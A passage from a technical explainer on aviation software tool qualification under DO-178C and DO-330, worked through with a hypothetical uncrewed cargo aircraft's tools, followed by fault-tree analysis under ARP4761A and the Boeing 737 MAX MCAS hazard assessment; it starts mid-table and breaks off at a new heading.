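| Verification tool | 2 | C, D | TQL-5 | Yes |
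| Verification tool | 3 | Any | TQL-5 | Yes |

The second row affects a company that has long used a verification tool to justify dropping other checks on Level A or B software. The company has to either requalify the tool or reinstate the checks, in which case TQL-5 is enough.

A company that makes no such declaration can avoid this. The FAA lets it modify DO-178B software and qualify the tools for that work under the DO-178B process. The company may even use its DO-178B processes for new software if, among other conditions, those processes have no known deficiencies and the company has already used them for a certified product at the same or a higher software level. Two companies could therefore use the same analysis program to drop the same tests on equally critical software, and only one would need to qualify it to TQL-4. This helps companies with older products, but the difference in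 qualification requirements has nothing to do with risk.

### The four tools of the cargo aircraft

The collision-avoidance software of the uncrewed cargo aircraft is Level B, so its tools come out as follows:

| Tool | How the team uses it | Criterion | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Produces the table of manoeuvres that the aircraft carries | 1 | TQL-2, unless the team fully verifies the table |
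| Encounter simulator | Tests the avoidance software, so that the team can drop other verification | 2 | TQL-4 |
| Result checker | Compares test outputs with expected ones | 3 | TQL-5 |
| Fault-tree program | Supports the system safety assessment | None | None under DO-178C |

**The optimiser** may need qualification even though it writes data rather than code. DO-178C has the term "parameter data item" for data that the airborne software uses but developers can keep in a separate file. According to the FAA's guide, developers who plan to use such data must decide its software level and consider whether the tools that produce it need qualification. Pothon likewise places tools that generate parameter data under Criterion 1.

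The team can avoid TQL-2 by verifying the whole table, probably with a second program that it qualifies to TQL-5. Pothon reports that developers have done this successfully for configuration files and databases, even very large ones, because a correct file is easy to specify. A table of manoeuvres is harder to verify because each correct entry is the result of a long calculation. A checker might still be simpler than the optimiser. For each situation, it could take the costs the optimiser calculated for the situations that might follow and confirm that the listed manoeuvre has the lowest cost. Neither qualifying the optimiser to TQL-2 nor using such a checker would reveal errors in the team's description of other aircraft.

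**The encounter simulator** falls under Criterion 2 only because the team uses its results to justify dropping other tests. Suppose DO-178C requires tests of how the software responds to aircraft approaching from behind. The team runs some of these in the simulator and, because of the results, drops a separate set of tests on a laboratory rig. The simulator then needs TQL-4. If the team kept the rig tests and used the simulator only to automate the tests run in the simulator, TQL-5 would be enough.

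The team may instead use the simulator only to calculate that the avoidance function removes 92% of the collision risk. This figure describes the safety of the aircraft among other traffic, and no DO-178C objective requires it. If the team claims no DO-178C credit from the simulator, the table of levels does not apply, even though the 92% may be the most important number in the safety case. The authority can still ask why the simulator's results should be trusted, but section 12.2 does not address that question.

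The official explanations in DO-330 cover narrower kinds of simulator. One imitates the aircraft's computer so that engineers can run the airborne program on a desktop machine. It needs TQL-5 if the team uses it to help show that the program is compatible with the real computer, and no qualification otherwise. Another runs a design model before any code exists. A developer may propose to leave it unqualified if the developer claims credit only for verifying the model. Pothon notes that this explanation avoids the disputed question of whether simulation can reduce testing. TQL-4 for the encounter simulator therefore follows from the wording of Criterion 2, not from a published example.

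**The result checker** takes over the comparison of actual and expected outputs, and the team drops no other activity, so Criterion 3 applies and the tool needs only TQL-5, even for Level A software. That may seem low, since nobody reads the results it passes. A checker that marked every result as a pass would make thousands of tests worthless, but the fault would be found as soon as someone gave it a few wrong outputs. A subtle fault, such as too wide a tolerance on one climb-rate value, is more worrying. A person comparing thousands of numbers would also miss some errors, and the committee had that standard in mind. However, Criterion 3 takes no account of how many other checks depend on the tool, and here the value of the whole test campaign depends on it.

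**The fault-tree program** does not belong in the table because DO-178C applies after the system safety assessment. Holloway and Graydon, who made DO-178C's implicit reasoning into an explicit argument, observed that it relies fundamentally on a separate safety process. That process sets the software level, which the software team does not have to justify again. No DO-178C objective depends on the fault tree, so there is no credit to claim for the program. Separate guidance covers the safety assessment.

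An error in the fault-tree program can nevertheless lower the levels of the other tools. ARP4754A, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, sometimes lets developers assign lower levels to parts that would have to fail together to cause a given failure. Pothon's summary shows that two independent parts can each be Level C when their joint failure would be hazardous, while a single part would have to be Level B. Suppose the team builds two different versions of the avoidance software, the fault-tree program finds no fault common to both, and the team therefore makes each version Level C. The optimiser then needs only TQL-3, and the simulator only TQL-5. If the program has missed a shared fault, none of these reductions is justified.

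### A simulator that trains the software

The simulator's classification would change if the team replaced the optimiser with machine learning. A training program could run a control policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into manoeuvres, through millions of simulated encounters, adjusting it after each one to make collisions and unnecessary turns rarer. The finished policy would then run on the aircraft.

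A mistake in the simulator could now put an error into the airborne software without anyone on the team making another. If simulated aircraft turned more slowly than real ones, the policy would learn to pass too close to them. Criterion 1 addresses this danger, and at Level B it would require TQL-2 instead of TQL-4. DO-178C does not discuss this case, so applying Criterion 1 here is an inference from the criterion's wording.

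It seems more sensible to treat the simulator and the training program as one tool than to count only the training program under Criterion 1. A developer could object that the training program writes the policy while the simulator produces only encounters, and a literal reading of the criterion supports this. But nobody verifies the encounters before the training program uses them, so an error in them can affect the policy. Pothon does something similar with a code generator and a checker that earn credit only as a pair. The Safety Critical Systems Club's comparison of data-preparation software to tools that can introduce errors also supports treating the two programs as one.

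The team could still avoid TQL-2 by fully verifying the policy, but this would be difficult if the policy were a large neural network. Its millions of parameters would have no individual requirements to be checked against, so the team would have to rely largely on testing how the policy behaves. If it ran those tests in the simulator that trained the policy, the simulator would fall under Criterion 1 for training and Criterion 2 for testing. DO-330 allows different levels for different functions of one tool, but only if the functions at the lower level cannot affect the output of the others. Training and testing would use the same model of how aircraft move, so the team would probably have to qualify that model to TQL-2 anyway.

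## What DO-330 requires of a tool at each qualification level

On the cargo aircraft project, the result checker needs TQL-5, the encounter simulator TQL-4 and the optimiser TQL-2. DO-330 specifies what the team must show for each. The committee based DO-330 on DO-178C, so much of it resembles the rules for airborne software. Pothon explains that the main addition is a table of seven objectives about the tool's use on a particular project.

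DO-330 needs this table because qualification usually involves two parties: the developer, who writes the tool, and the user, who relies on it to develop or check airborne software. They may be separate companies or teams within one company, but in either case the user deals with the certification authority.

### The steps of a qualification

The team using the tool first tells the authority, in the plan for the airborne software, what it will use the tool for, which DO-178C activities the tool will replace, and which level it proposes. From TQL-4 upwards, the team also writes a separate qualification plan for the tool. At TQL-5 this separate plan is optional, but according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), if the team omits it, the airborne software plan must describe the tool and its interfaces, the planned evidence and each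 organisation's responsibilities. It must also explain how the team will ensure that the tool is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A simulator that generates random encounters can still be deterministic if the team treats the random seed, the number from which the program derives its random choices, as part of the input.

The user then writes the tool operational requirements, which state what the tool must do in this project and need to cover only the functions the team will use. The developer uses these to write the tool requirements, which are more detailed and cover every function of the tool. DO-178B did not clearly distinguish the two sets of requirements.

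The user installs the finished tool on the computers where engineers will run it. A simulator that worked on the developer's machine might give different results with another operating system or math library, so the user verifies the tool there by running prepared cases and comparing the outputs with the operational requirements.

Verification cannot show that a requirement is missing, so DO-330 also requires validation. Reviewers check whether the operational requirements are complete and relevant to the credit the team wants. Engineers also run the installed tool to see whether it meets the project's needs, including unwritten ones. If the team wants to drop its laboratory tests of aircraft approaching from behind, but no operational requirement covers such approaches, the simulator could pass verification, but validation should reveal the gap. DO-178C leaves validation of airborne software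 requirements to the system engineers.

At every level, someone must also review the tool's known problems and decide whether any of them affects the operational requirements. Pothon admits that this may be difficult without information from the tool's vendor, but the committee wanted users to find limitations that might reduce the credit they can claim. For example, if the simulator is known to miscalculate very steep turns, the team could keep its other tests for those turns.

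Finally, the team gives the authority its evidence. By then the two should already have agreed on how the team would show compliance.

| Activity | Tool's user | Tool's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Declares the need, the intended use and the level | Plans how to develop and test the tool |
| Requirements | Writes the operational requirements | Turns them into detailed tool requirements |
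| Production | Installs the tool | Designs, codes and builds it |
| Checking | Verifies and validates the installed tool | Reviews the design and code, and tests the tool in a test environment |
| Version control and quality assurance | Covers the user's own work | Covers the developer's own work |
| Dealings with the authority | Responsible for all of them | Supplies evidence to the user |

### TQL-5: checking the tool from outside

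In *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, Lawford counts 14 objectives at TQL-5. Six cover the operational requirements and the installed tool, and four cover dealings with the authority, including the review of known problems. Two cover version control, requiring the team to identify exactly which version it qualified and to keep an archive from which it can recover that version. The last two cover quality assurance, in which an independent person confirms that the team followed its plans and that the tool and its records are in order.

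The user can do all this without seeing the tool's code or any of the developer's records. For the result checker, the team might require a "fail" whenever a climb rate differs from the expected value by more than 10 feet per minute. It could then run the checker on a few hundred pairs of values, some just inside the limit and some just outside, and compare the results with answers worked out by hand.

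Under DO-330, quality assurance staff check the work against approved tool plans, but a TQL-5 tool has no such plans, which has confused users. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1008 Inconsistency between Tool Qualification Assurance objectives and Tool Planning process objectives* (2018) resolves this by treating the description in the airborne software plan as the tool plan. The forum's papers are informational and do not bind any authority.

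### Operational requirements for the encounter simulator

The simulator's operational requirements might include the following. The numbers are invented.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Closest approach | For two aircraft in straight, steady flight, the simulator calculates the smallest horizontal distance to within 1 foot. It records a near collision if, at any moment, the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. |
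| Random sampling | The simulator draws encounters from the distributions in the encounter file. If 10% of encounters should have a certain range of speeds, a run of 100,000 contains between 9,700 and 10,300 of them. The same seed always gives the same encounters. |
| Time step | The simulator updates each aircraft's position and velocity every 0.1 seconds. It looks for near collisions between updates as well as at them. |
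| Logging | For every encounter the user requests, the log records the seed, the software versions, the smallest distances and the outcome. This includes encounters that stop early. |
| Invalid input | If a value is missing or out of range, the simulator rejects the encounter file, identifies the value and produces no results. |

An engineer can test the first requirement with a short calculation. Let **r** be the horizontal position of the other aircraft relative to the cargo aircraft, and **v** its relative velocity. In straight, steady flight, the two are closest at time

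t = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

and the distance between them is then the length of **r** + t**v**. Suppose the other aircraft starts 6,000 feet ahead and 300 feet to the right, and approaches at 600 feet per second. Then **r** · **v** is −3,600,000 and **v** · **v** is 360,000, so the aircraft are closest after 10 seconds, when they are 300 feet apart. The simulator should give the same answer.

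The time-step requirement guards against mistaking a collision that happens between position checks for a miss. If two aircraft approach head-on at a combined 1,200 feet per second and the simulator checks their positions once a second, a collision halfway between two checks will look like a 600-foot miss. Checking every 0.1 seconds reduces the largest error of this kind to 60 feet, and searching between updates removes it.

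The words "at any moment" matter too, because a simulator that checks the height difference only when two aircraft are closest horizontally can miss a near collision. Suppose one aircraft is 130 feet above the other at that point, which is not a near collision. If they are moving apart horizontally at 300 feet per second while the height difference shrinks by 50 feet per second, then one second later they are 300 feet apart horizontally and 80 feet apart vertically, which is a near collision that the simulator will not count.

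The sampling requirement allows for chance variation. A correct simulator would give a result outside the range of 9,700 to 10,300 about once in 600 runs.

### TQL-4: looking at what the tool is meant to do inside

By Lawford's figures, TQL-4 adds 24 objectives, for a total of 38. Most of the added objectives arise because the developer must now supply tool requirements. According to Holloway and Graydon, the team must show that these requirements are consistent with the operational requirements and with one another, that they are testable, and that their algorithms are accurate. The team must also show that they include user instructions and define how the tool responds to errors.

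The developer must plan the work, test all the tool requirements, control changes and track problem reports. The review of the operational requirements is also stricter, and checks that they are complete, accurate, consistent and verifiable.

The rules on errors are especially useful for a simulator. Pothon explains that the tool requirements should identify how the tool can fail and state what it does in each case, so that it does not produce a wrong result that looks normal. Testers then trigger these failures.

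Some errors in the simulator would probably come to light at TQL-5, while others might not appear until TQL-4:

| Error in the simulator | Tests at TQL-5 | Extra work at TQL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| It checks for near collisions only at updates | Found by a fast head-on encounter | Not needed |
| It leaves encounters that stop early out of the log | Found by making one stop early and counting the entries | Not needed |
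| It reads a missing climb rate as zero | Found by a file with a missing value | Not needed |
| It mishandles two aircraft with the same velocity | Easily missed | Review of the algorithm and its error conditions should find it |
| It repeats encounters in very long runs | Easily missed in shorter test runs | A requirement for a fresh seed each time, with a test at the longest permitted run, should find it |
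| It switches to a longer time step in large batches | Missed unless a test uses a large batch | The tool requirements must describe this function, so reviewers can question it |
| Its encounter file understates how fast other aircraft climb | Not found | Not found |

The error with equal velocities comes from the formula for the closest approach. If the aircraft have the same velocity, **v** is zero and the program divides zero by zero. In many programming languages the result is a special value meaning "not a number", and testing whether it is less than 500 always gives false. The tool would then count two aircraft flying side by side, 200 feet apart, as safe. An engineer testing from outside would have to think of this case without seeing the formula. At TQL-4 the formula should be in the tool requirements, where a reviewer can check what happens when the denominator is zero.

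Repeated encounters are harder to notice, because every encounter looks normal by itself. Suppose the simulator uses the encounter's number as its seed, but a programmer stored that number in a variable that returns to zero after 65,535. A run of a million encounters would contain only 65,536 different ones, each repeated about 15 times. The estimate of how much risk the avoidance function removes would look nearly four times as precise as it was. A test with 100,000 encounters would probably still satisfy the sampling requirement.

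This division is not exact, because a careful tester might find either error at TQL-5 and a careless reviewer might miss both at TQL-4. The last error in the table is in the team's description of the world, and only a comparison with real flights could reveal it.

Missing log entries can affect the main result. In the earlier example, the avoidance function reduced near collisions from 1,000 to 80, or by 92%. If 20 of those 80 encounters stopped early and were not logged, the team would count 60 and report a 94% reduction.

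### TQL-3 to TQL-1: reviewing the code

DO-330 does not require anyone to review the tool's source code at TQL-5 or TQL-4. At TQL-3, the developer must write and follow standards for requirements, design and code. The developer must also write low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and reviewers must check the code against them. The step from TQL-4 to TQL-3 is therefore large, while the steps to TQL-2 and TQL-1 add few new objectives but make the checking stricter.

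| Level | Main additions | New objectives |
|---|---|---|
| TQL-5 | Operational requirements, checks of the installed tool, known problems | 14 |
| TQL-4 | Tool requirements, planning, tests that cover the tool requirements | 24 |
| TQL-3 | Development standards, low-level requirements, code review, statement coverage | About 30 |
| TQL-2 | Decision coverage; independent checking for 16 objectives | 4 |
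| TQL-1 | Modified condition/decision coverage; independent checking for 11 more objectives | 2 |

The figures for TQL-5 and TQL-4 are Lawford's. The others come from counting the new claims in Holloway and Graydon's argument, and those claims may not match the objectives one for one. With these counts, the total for TQL-1 is in the seventies, close to the 71 objectives for Level A software.

Independent checking matters because authors tend to repeat their mistakes. If the optimiser's programmer has misunderstood how to calculate the penalty for a turn, any test they write will probably contain the same mistake.

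The developer derives tests from the requirements, then measures how thoroughly they exercised the code. At TQL-3, this includes checking how well the tests covered the data that parts of the program exchange and the ways one part can start another. It also includes statement coverage, the simplest of three measures that become stricter as the level rises.

Suppose the simulator should count a near collision when the horizontal distance is below 500 feet *and* the vertical distance is below 100 feet, but the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and". The two comparisons are called conditions, and together they form a decision. The table shows the fewest tests that satisfy each measure for this line, with the horizontal distance first.

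| Measure | Required from | What the tests must do | Sufficient tests | Is the error certain to appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | TQL-3 | Run every instruction at least once | 400 and 50 feet | No |
| Decision coverage | TQL-2 | Also make every decision come out both true and false | 400 and 50; 3,000 and 2,000 | No |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | TQL-1 | Also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | 3,000 and 2,000; 400 and 2,000; 3,000 and 50 | Yes |

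With 400 and 50 feet, both conditions are true, so "and" and "or" give the same answer, as they do when both conditions are false. MC/DC requires tests in which only one condition is true. In one such test, an aircraft passes 2,000 feet above the other, the faulty program counts a near collision, and the tester can see the error. For a decision with ten independent conditions, MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

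If the programmer had left out the vertical condition altogether, none of the three coverage measures would require a test for it, because the condition would not be in the code. A test based on the requirement should find the omission. The simulator needs only TQL-4, so the team does not have to measure its structural coverage. The optimiser, at TQL-2, needs decision coverage, and would need MC/DC if the avoidance software were Level A.

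The two highest levels also cover ready-made routines that the tool uses, such as those that read files or allocate memory. At TQL-2, reviewers check that the developer has identified these routines and defined their interfaces correctly. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise each of these routines.

### Bought-in tools

A company that sells simulators to many customers cannot start from one project's operational requirements, so DO-330 lets it write general operational requirements and verify the tool against them. Users add their project's specific requirements, including any limits on how engineers may use the tool, and validate the combined set against the certification credit they want.

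The tool's vendor and user are each responsible for the quality of their own work. The one exception in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1007* (2020), a paper on purchased tools, is that only the vendor has to show that it followed its development standards. The user carries out the final conformity review as part of the project.

Vendors often sell a qualification kit with the tool. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), a kit may include descriptions of the tool's functions, instructions, a list of error messages, requirements and test reports. The user still has full responsibility for the qualification. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* says that a tool is qualified only for a specific project and a specific credit, although qualifying it on one project makes success on the next much more likely.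 A buyer should therefore check a kit against the intended use. For example, tests that cover only aircraft in straight flight offer little support to a team that wants to simulate turns.

### New versions and new computers

A team that has qualified a tool will usually want to use it again. What DO-330 requires then depends on what has changed:

- **Nothing has changed.** The team can reuse the earlier evidence if the new project needs the same level or a lower one, and if the version, the operational requirements and the environment are the same.
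- **Only the environment has changed,** for example because the team has bought new workstations. The user shows that the developer's test environment still represents the real one, and reviews the verification and validation of the installed tool. The developer need not be involved.
- **The tool has changed.** The team analyses the effects of the change and repeats the checks that it may have invalidated.

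In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) interprets these rules as requiring the team to show that a change, whatever its size, does not affect the connection between the tool's output and the objectives it supports. A new screen layout might require little work even if it changes thousands of lines of code, while a one-line change to how the simulator rounds distances could alter which encounters count as near collisions.

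These rules are awkward for a tool that changes often. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on a program that analyses software for errors, notes that any release changing the program's capabilities may need requalification. A team therefore has a reason to keep an old version for years, even after the developer has fixed faults in it. That may be sensible, because the team knows the old version's faults and not the new one's, but it makes the review of known problems more important. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (2017), Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated another approach, qualifying a separate program that checks the tool's results.

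### Tools used to qualify other tools

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains DO-330's rule for tools that developers use to build or check other tools. The rule applies when nobody verifies the supporting tool's output. A supporting tool that could put an error into the main tool needs the same qualification level as the main tool, while one that could only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5. A tool that supports the qualification of a TQL-5 tool needs no qualification.

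If the optimiser's developer draws part of the design as a diagram and uses a code generator to turn it into a program, the generator needs TQL-2, as the optimiser does, unless the developer verifies the generated code. A program that checks the optimiser's code against the coding standards needs only TQL-5, and a script that helps engineers test that program needs no qualification, so a series of checking tools soon reaches one that is exempt. When one generator is used to build another, the requirement passes back to each earlier generator until someone verifies an output.

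Stopping at TQL-5 makes sense because three things must go wrong before a fault in the script can affect the aircraft. The script must miss a fault in the checking program, that fault must hide a mistake in the optimiser, and the optimiser's other tests must miss the mistake. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be 1 in 8,000. The chance would be higher if the script and the checking program used the same faulty library.

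Pothon points out that Criterion 2 does not apply to these supporting tools. An analysis program therefore needs TQL-4 if a team uses it to justify dropping other tests of Level B airborne software, but only TQL-5 if the optimiser's developer uses it to drop tests of the optimiser. The optimiser produces a table that goes straight into the Level B software, so it is hard to see why the program should get less scrutiny when it is used on the optimiser.

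### What the standards take for granted

In a study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon examined why meeting these objectives should give confidence. They found that DO-178C's argument depends on correct system requirements as well as on a separate safety process. Correct software is safe only if the requirements it meets include everything necessary for safety.

The study therefore warns that DO-178C alone would not serve industries in which software developers usually write their own requirements. Tool teams can be in a similar position. The engineers who want to use the simulator also write its operational requirements and judge whether those requirements are sufficient. The validation objectives require this judgment, but at TQL-4 DO-330 does not require anyone independent to make it.

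If developers of airborne software add a requirement that does not come from the system requirements, DO-178C requires them to report it to the people responsible for the safety assessment. For a requirement added by a tool developer, DO-330 requires only a check that it does not harm the functions and outputs in the operational requirements. Suppose the simulator's developer decides to end each encounter as soon as the aircraft begin to move apart. This would not conflict with the sample requirements above, which do not specify when an encounter ends. But the simulator would never show an avoidance manoeuvre that leads the cargo aircraft into a second near collision with the same aircraft. A safety analyst might notice the problem immediately, but DO-330 does not require anyone to tell an analyst about the decision.

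The study also found that the argument depends heavily on the quality of the documents teams offer as evidence. DO-178C expects these documents to be complete, but none of its objectives specifically requires a team to show that its software requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon suggest that this may be one reason why some assessors reportedly demand much more work than others. DO-330 does make completeness of the operational requirements an objective from TQL-4 upwards. Even so, it is much easier for a reviewer to confirm that each listed requirement is clear than to confirm that none is missing.

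The reasons for many objectives are also missing. Committee members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives in DO-178C were necessary, but often disagreed about why, and even more about which objectives should apply at which software level. In many places, Holloway and Graydon therefore could not reconstruct the reasoning without guessing. DO-330 took over much of this structure, so it may not explain why decision coverage starts at TQL-2 and not at TQL-3.

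Holloway and Graydon concluded that nobody can judge whether the evidence is adequate without the details of a real project. A simulator team could meet every TQL-4 objective on paper with tests that never include two aircraft flying at the same velocity, and an assessor would have to read the tests to find that gap.

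## Hazard-analysis tools in the aircraft safety assessment

The fault-tree program on the cargo aircraft project has no tool qualification level because analysts use it in the safety assessment, which comes before the work that DO-178C governs. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers developing the aircraft and its systems as a whole. It refers readers to DO-178C for software and to a companion guideline, ARP4761A, for the safety assessment.

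In the process Mbaye and colleagues describe, analysts begin with a functional hazard assessment, first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. In the preliminary system safety assessment, they examine a proposed design and derive requirements, for example that two computers must not share a power supply. In the final system safety assessment, they check whether the finished system meets these requirements. Analysts can use fault trees in both the preliminary and final assessments, so the same error in a fault-tree program could lead them to choose a poor design and then make that design appear to comply.

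### What the guidelines ask of tools

ARP4761A and ARP4754B appeared together in December 2023. According to *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, a page from the software vendor Jama Software, ARP4761A introduces model-based safety analysis as a formal method, in which a program works out the effects of failures from a model of the system. ARP4761A also has an appendix on assigning development assurance levels, the system-level counterpart of software levels. Recognising model-based safety analysis as a method does not settle how strictly anyone must check the program that carries it out.

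SAE International's *AIR6276 Use of Models and Tools for Aircraft Systems Development* (2026) covers models and tools in work under ARP4754, including those already used to support safety analysis. It suggests that a team first identify how a model or tool contributes to a decision, then consider the effect of an error, and then choose ways to limit that effect or increase confidence. Its two worked examples are a model for designing an aircraft's roll control and a tool that checks the connections in an avionics network.

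The cargo aircraft team might use its fault-tree program to decide whether one power supply is enough and whether two versions of the avoidance software can each be Level C. An error in the program that hides a shared failure would affect both decisions. The team could therefore recalculate the most important parts of the tree by hand.

AIR6276 is an information report, so it offers a strategy rather than requirements. Neither its scope statement nor ARP4754B's mentions a scale of levels like the one in DO-178C. In *Fault Tree Analysis Calculations*, a discussion on EASA's website, an engineer who prepares safety documents for aircraft approvals describes how this works in practice. In their experience, EASA does not certify fault-tree programs or keep a list of accepted ones, but companies are reluctant to move away from the most common products. This is one person's account, not EASA's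 position. A program's wide use is also weak evidence that its rarely needed features work correctly.

### From a tree to a probability

Suppose the collision-avoidance function has two computers, either of which can run it alone, and both take power from one supply. The function's worst failure, a wrong manoeuvre, is hazardous. The team has classed loss of the function as major, so its probability should be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. In any hour, each computer has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing and the supply has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance.

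The analyst enters a tree with "function lost" at the top. Below it are two branches, one for each computer, and both must occur. A branch occurs if its computer fails or the supply fails. With C₁ and C₂ for the computers and P for the supply, the tree is

function lost = (C₁ or P) and (C₂ or P)

The program multiplies this out into four combinations: C₁ with C₂, C₁ with P, P with C₂, and P with P. The last is just P. Since P alone is enough to lose the function, the program can drop the two combinations that pair it with a computer. Two remain: {P} and {C₁, C₂}. These are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. Their total probability is

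2 × 10⁻⁵ + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁵

which is twice the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the supply, so the team should add a second supply and not spend money on better computers.

Suppose the calculation treats the two branches as independent. Each has a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and multiplying them gives 1.44 × 10⁻⁸. This is about 1,400 times too low, and it makes the design appear to meet the limit by a wide margin. The list of cut sets would also be wrong, because it would omit a failure that disables the function by itself. This omission would matter even more for a catastrophic condition, because the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause one.

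Real trees are much larger. A system with 1,000 possible failures has about 166 million groups of three, and a program may run out of time or memory if it keeps every cut set. Analysts therefore set a truncation limit, and the program discards cut sets that fall below a certain probability or contain more than a certain number of failures. Truncation always makes the total too low. Suppose the maximum allowed probability of a hazardous condition is 10⁻⁷, and the program reports 6 × 10⁻⁸ after discarding 200,000 cut sets with an average probability of 4 × 10⁻¹³. The discarded sets add 8 × 10⁻⁸, which brings the true total to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, above the allowed maximum. The analyst can check for this by lowering the truncation limit and seeing whether the total rises.

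A saved list of cut sets can also become misleading when conditions change. If a discarded set has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹³ and includes a sensor with a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing, the set's probability rises to 5 × 10⁻⁹ when the aircraft takes off with that sensor already broken. A program that reuses the old list will still omit the set.

Programs also approximate when they combine the cut sets. Suppose a top event has two cut sets, {A, B} and {A, C}, where A has a probability of 0.5 and B and C each have a probability of 0.4. Each set then has a probability of 0.2.

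| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-event approximation | Adds the probabilities of the cut sets | 0.40 |
| Minimal cut upper bound | Treats the cut sets as independent and calculates the chance that at least one occurs | 0.36 |
| Inclusion–exclusion | Adds the cut sets, then corrects for cases in which several occur together | 0.32 (exact) |
| Binary decision diagram | Follows each failure through a branching diagram of "happens" and "does not happen" | 0.32 (exact) |

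The difference is tiny for ordinary equipment failures but can matter when the tree includes likely conditions, such as bad weather or nearby traffic. In a tree of simple "and" and "or" connections, both approximations give results that are either exact or too high, so they may create some unnecessary work for the team but will not make a design look safer than it is. Truncation is more dangerous because it can make the result too low.

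### Wrong program, incomplete model, false assumption

The misleading figure of 1.44 × 10⁻⁸ could come from any of three faults, which need different remedies:

| Fault | In the power-supply example | How someone might find it | Would DO-330 testing find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong program | The program multiplies the two branches without noticing that both contain P | Run a tree with a repeated failure and a known answer | Yes, if the tests include such a tree |
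| Incomplete model | The analyst enters the one supply under two names, so the tree contains no shared failure | Compare the tree with the design | No |
| False assumption | The design has two supplies and so does the tree, but both depend on the same generator | Inspect or test the real aircraft | No |

A team could apply DO-330 to its fault-tree program even though DO-178C does not require it. The operational requirements would include recognising repeated failures, and a short test would show whether the program does so. But at every qualification level, the evidence would cover only how the program processes the tree it is given.

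If the team adds a requirement that the program warn the analyst when two entries have the same part number, the program can catch some modelling mistakes, and DO-330 then covers that function. The program still cannot warn about a part that nobody entered.

An incomplete model is usually harder to correct than a false assumption that analysts have written down, because an omission leaves nothing to check. Some numbers in a fault tree also depend on assumptions about how people will operate the aircraft. If a backup fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and mechanics test it every 200 hours, the chance that it is broken is about 1 in 1,000 on average. If an airline tests it only every 2,000 hours, the chance rises to about 1 in 100, and the tree's result is out of date even though no part has changed.

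*Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020) examines accidents and incidents in which a fault in one system spread to others. The FAA sponsored the study but did not adopt it as policy. On a Qantas Airbus A330 in 2008, a faulty unit sent the flight-control system false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The system responded by pitching the aircraft down, and 53 people went to hospital, 12 of them with serious injuries.

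Wilkinson and colleagues point out that in such cases the systems that receive the bad data typically behave as their requirements specify. The requirements are incomplete, and checking the software against them under DO-178C cannot reveal that. A fault tree could have the same gap if its author considered that the unit might stop sending data but not that it might send wrong data.

### The hazard assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX

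Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that Boeing's assessment of MCAS depended on assumptions about pilots that did not match what happened on the two flights.

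In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing classed unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as major. To support this classification, Boeing had pilots fly the failure in an engineering simulator, with the simulated stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail, moving as far and as fast as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel beside them turn and the nose go down, and felt the control column become heavier.

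The tests did not include anything that could make MCAS act wrongly, such as a false angle-of-attack reading. On both accident flights, a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS and several warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The pilots in the simulator had experienced none of these warnings, and the stabiliser safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not include them.

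Boeing told the investigators that it wanted to test the pilots' response regardless of the cause. This makes some sense because one test can then cover every fault that moves the stabiliser in the same way. But the approach works only if the fault has no other effects that could distract or confuse the crew.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, need no exceptional skill or strength, immediately act to reduce the force on the column, and follow the procedure they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. The real crews behaved differently from the assumptions and from one another:

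- On the Lion Air flight before the first accident, with the same faulty reading, the crew switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. They landed safely.
- On the next flight of the same aircraft, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully at the end.
- The Ethiopian Airlines crew appear to have switched off the trim and later switched it back on, after which MCAS acted again.

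Because of this classification, Boeing had to show only that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for a major condition. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures would have applied to MCAS, which one faulty sensor could activate.

The NTSB based its findings on preliminary information and mentioned other factors in the crews' responses, so the simulator tests do not fully explain the accidents. They do clearly show how a false assumption can go undetected in a tool that may have worked perfectly. Nothing in the findings suggests that the simulator calculated the aircraft's motion wrongly, and a closer review of its code would not have added the missing alerts.

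A better test would have fed a false sensor reading into the simulator and simulated all its effects. That would have required a simulator that also reproduced the air-data and warning systems, so the choice of test affects what the tool must do. The NTSB called for more robust tools and methods for validating assumptions about how pilots respond to failures.

### How the US nuclear regulator checked its risk program

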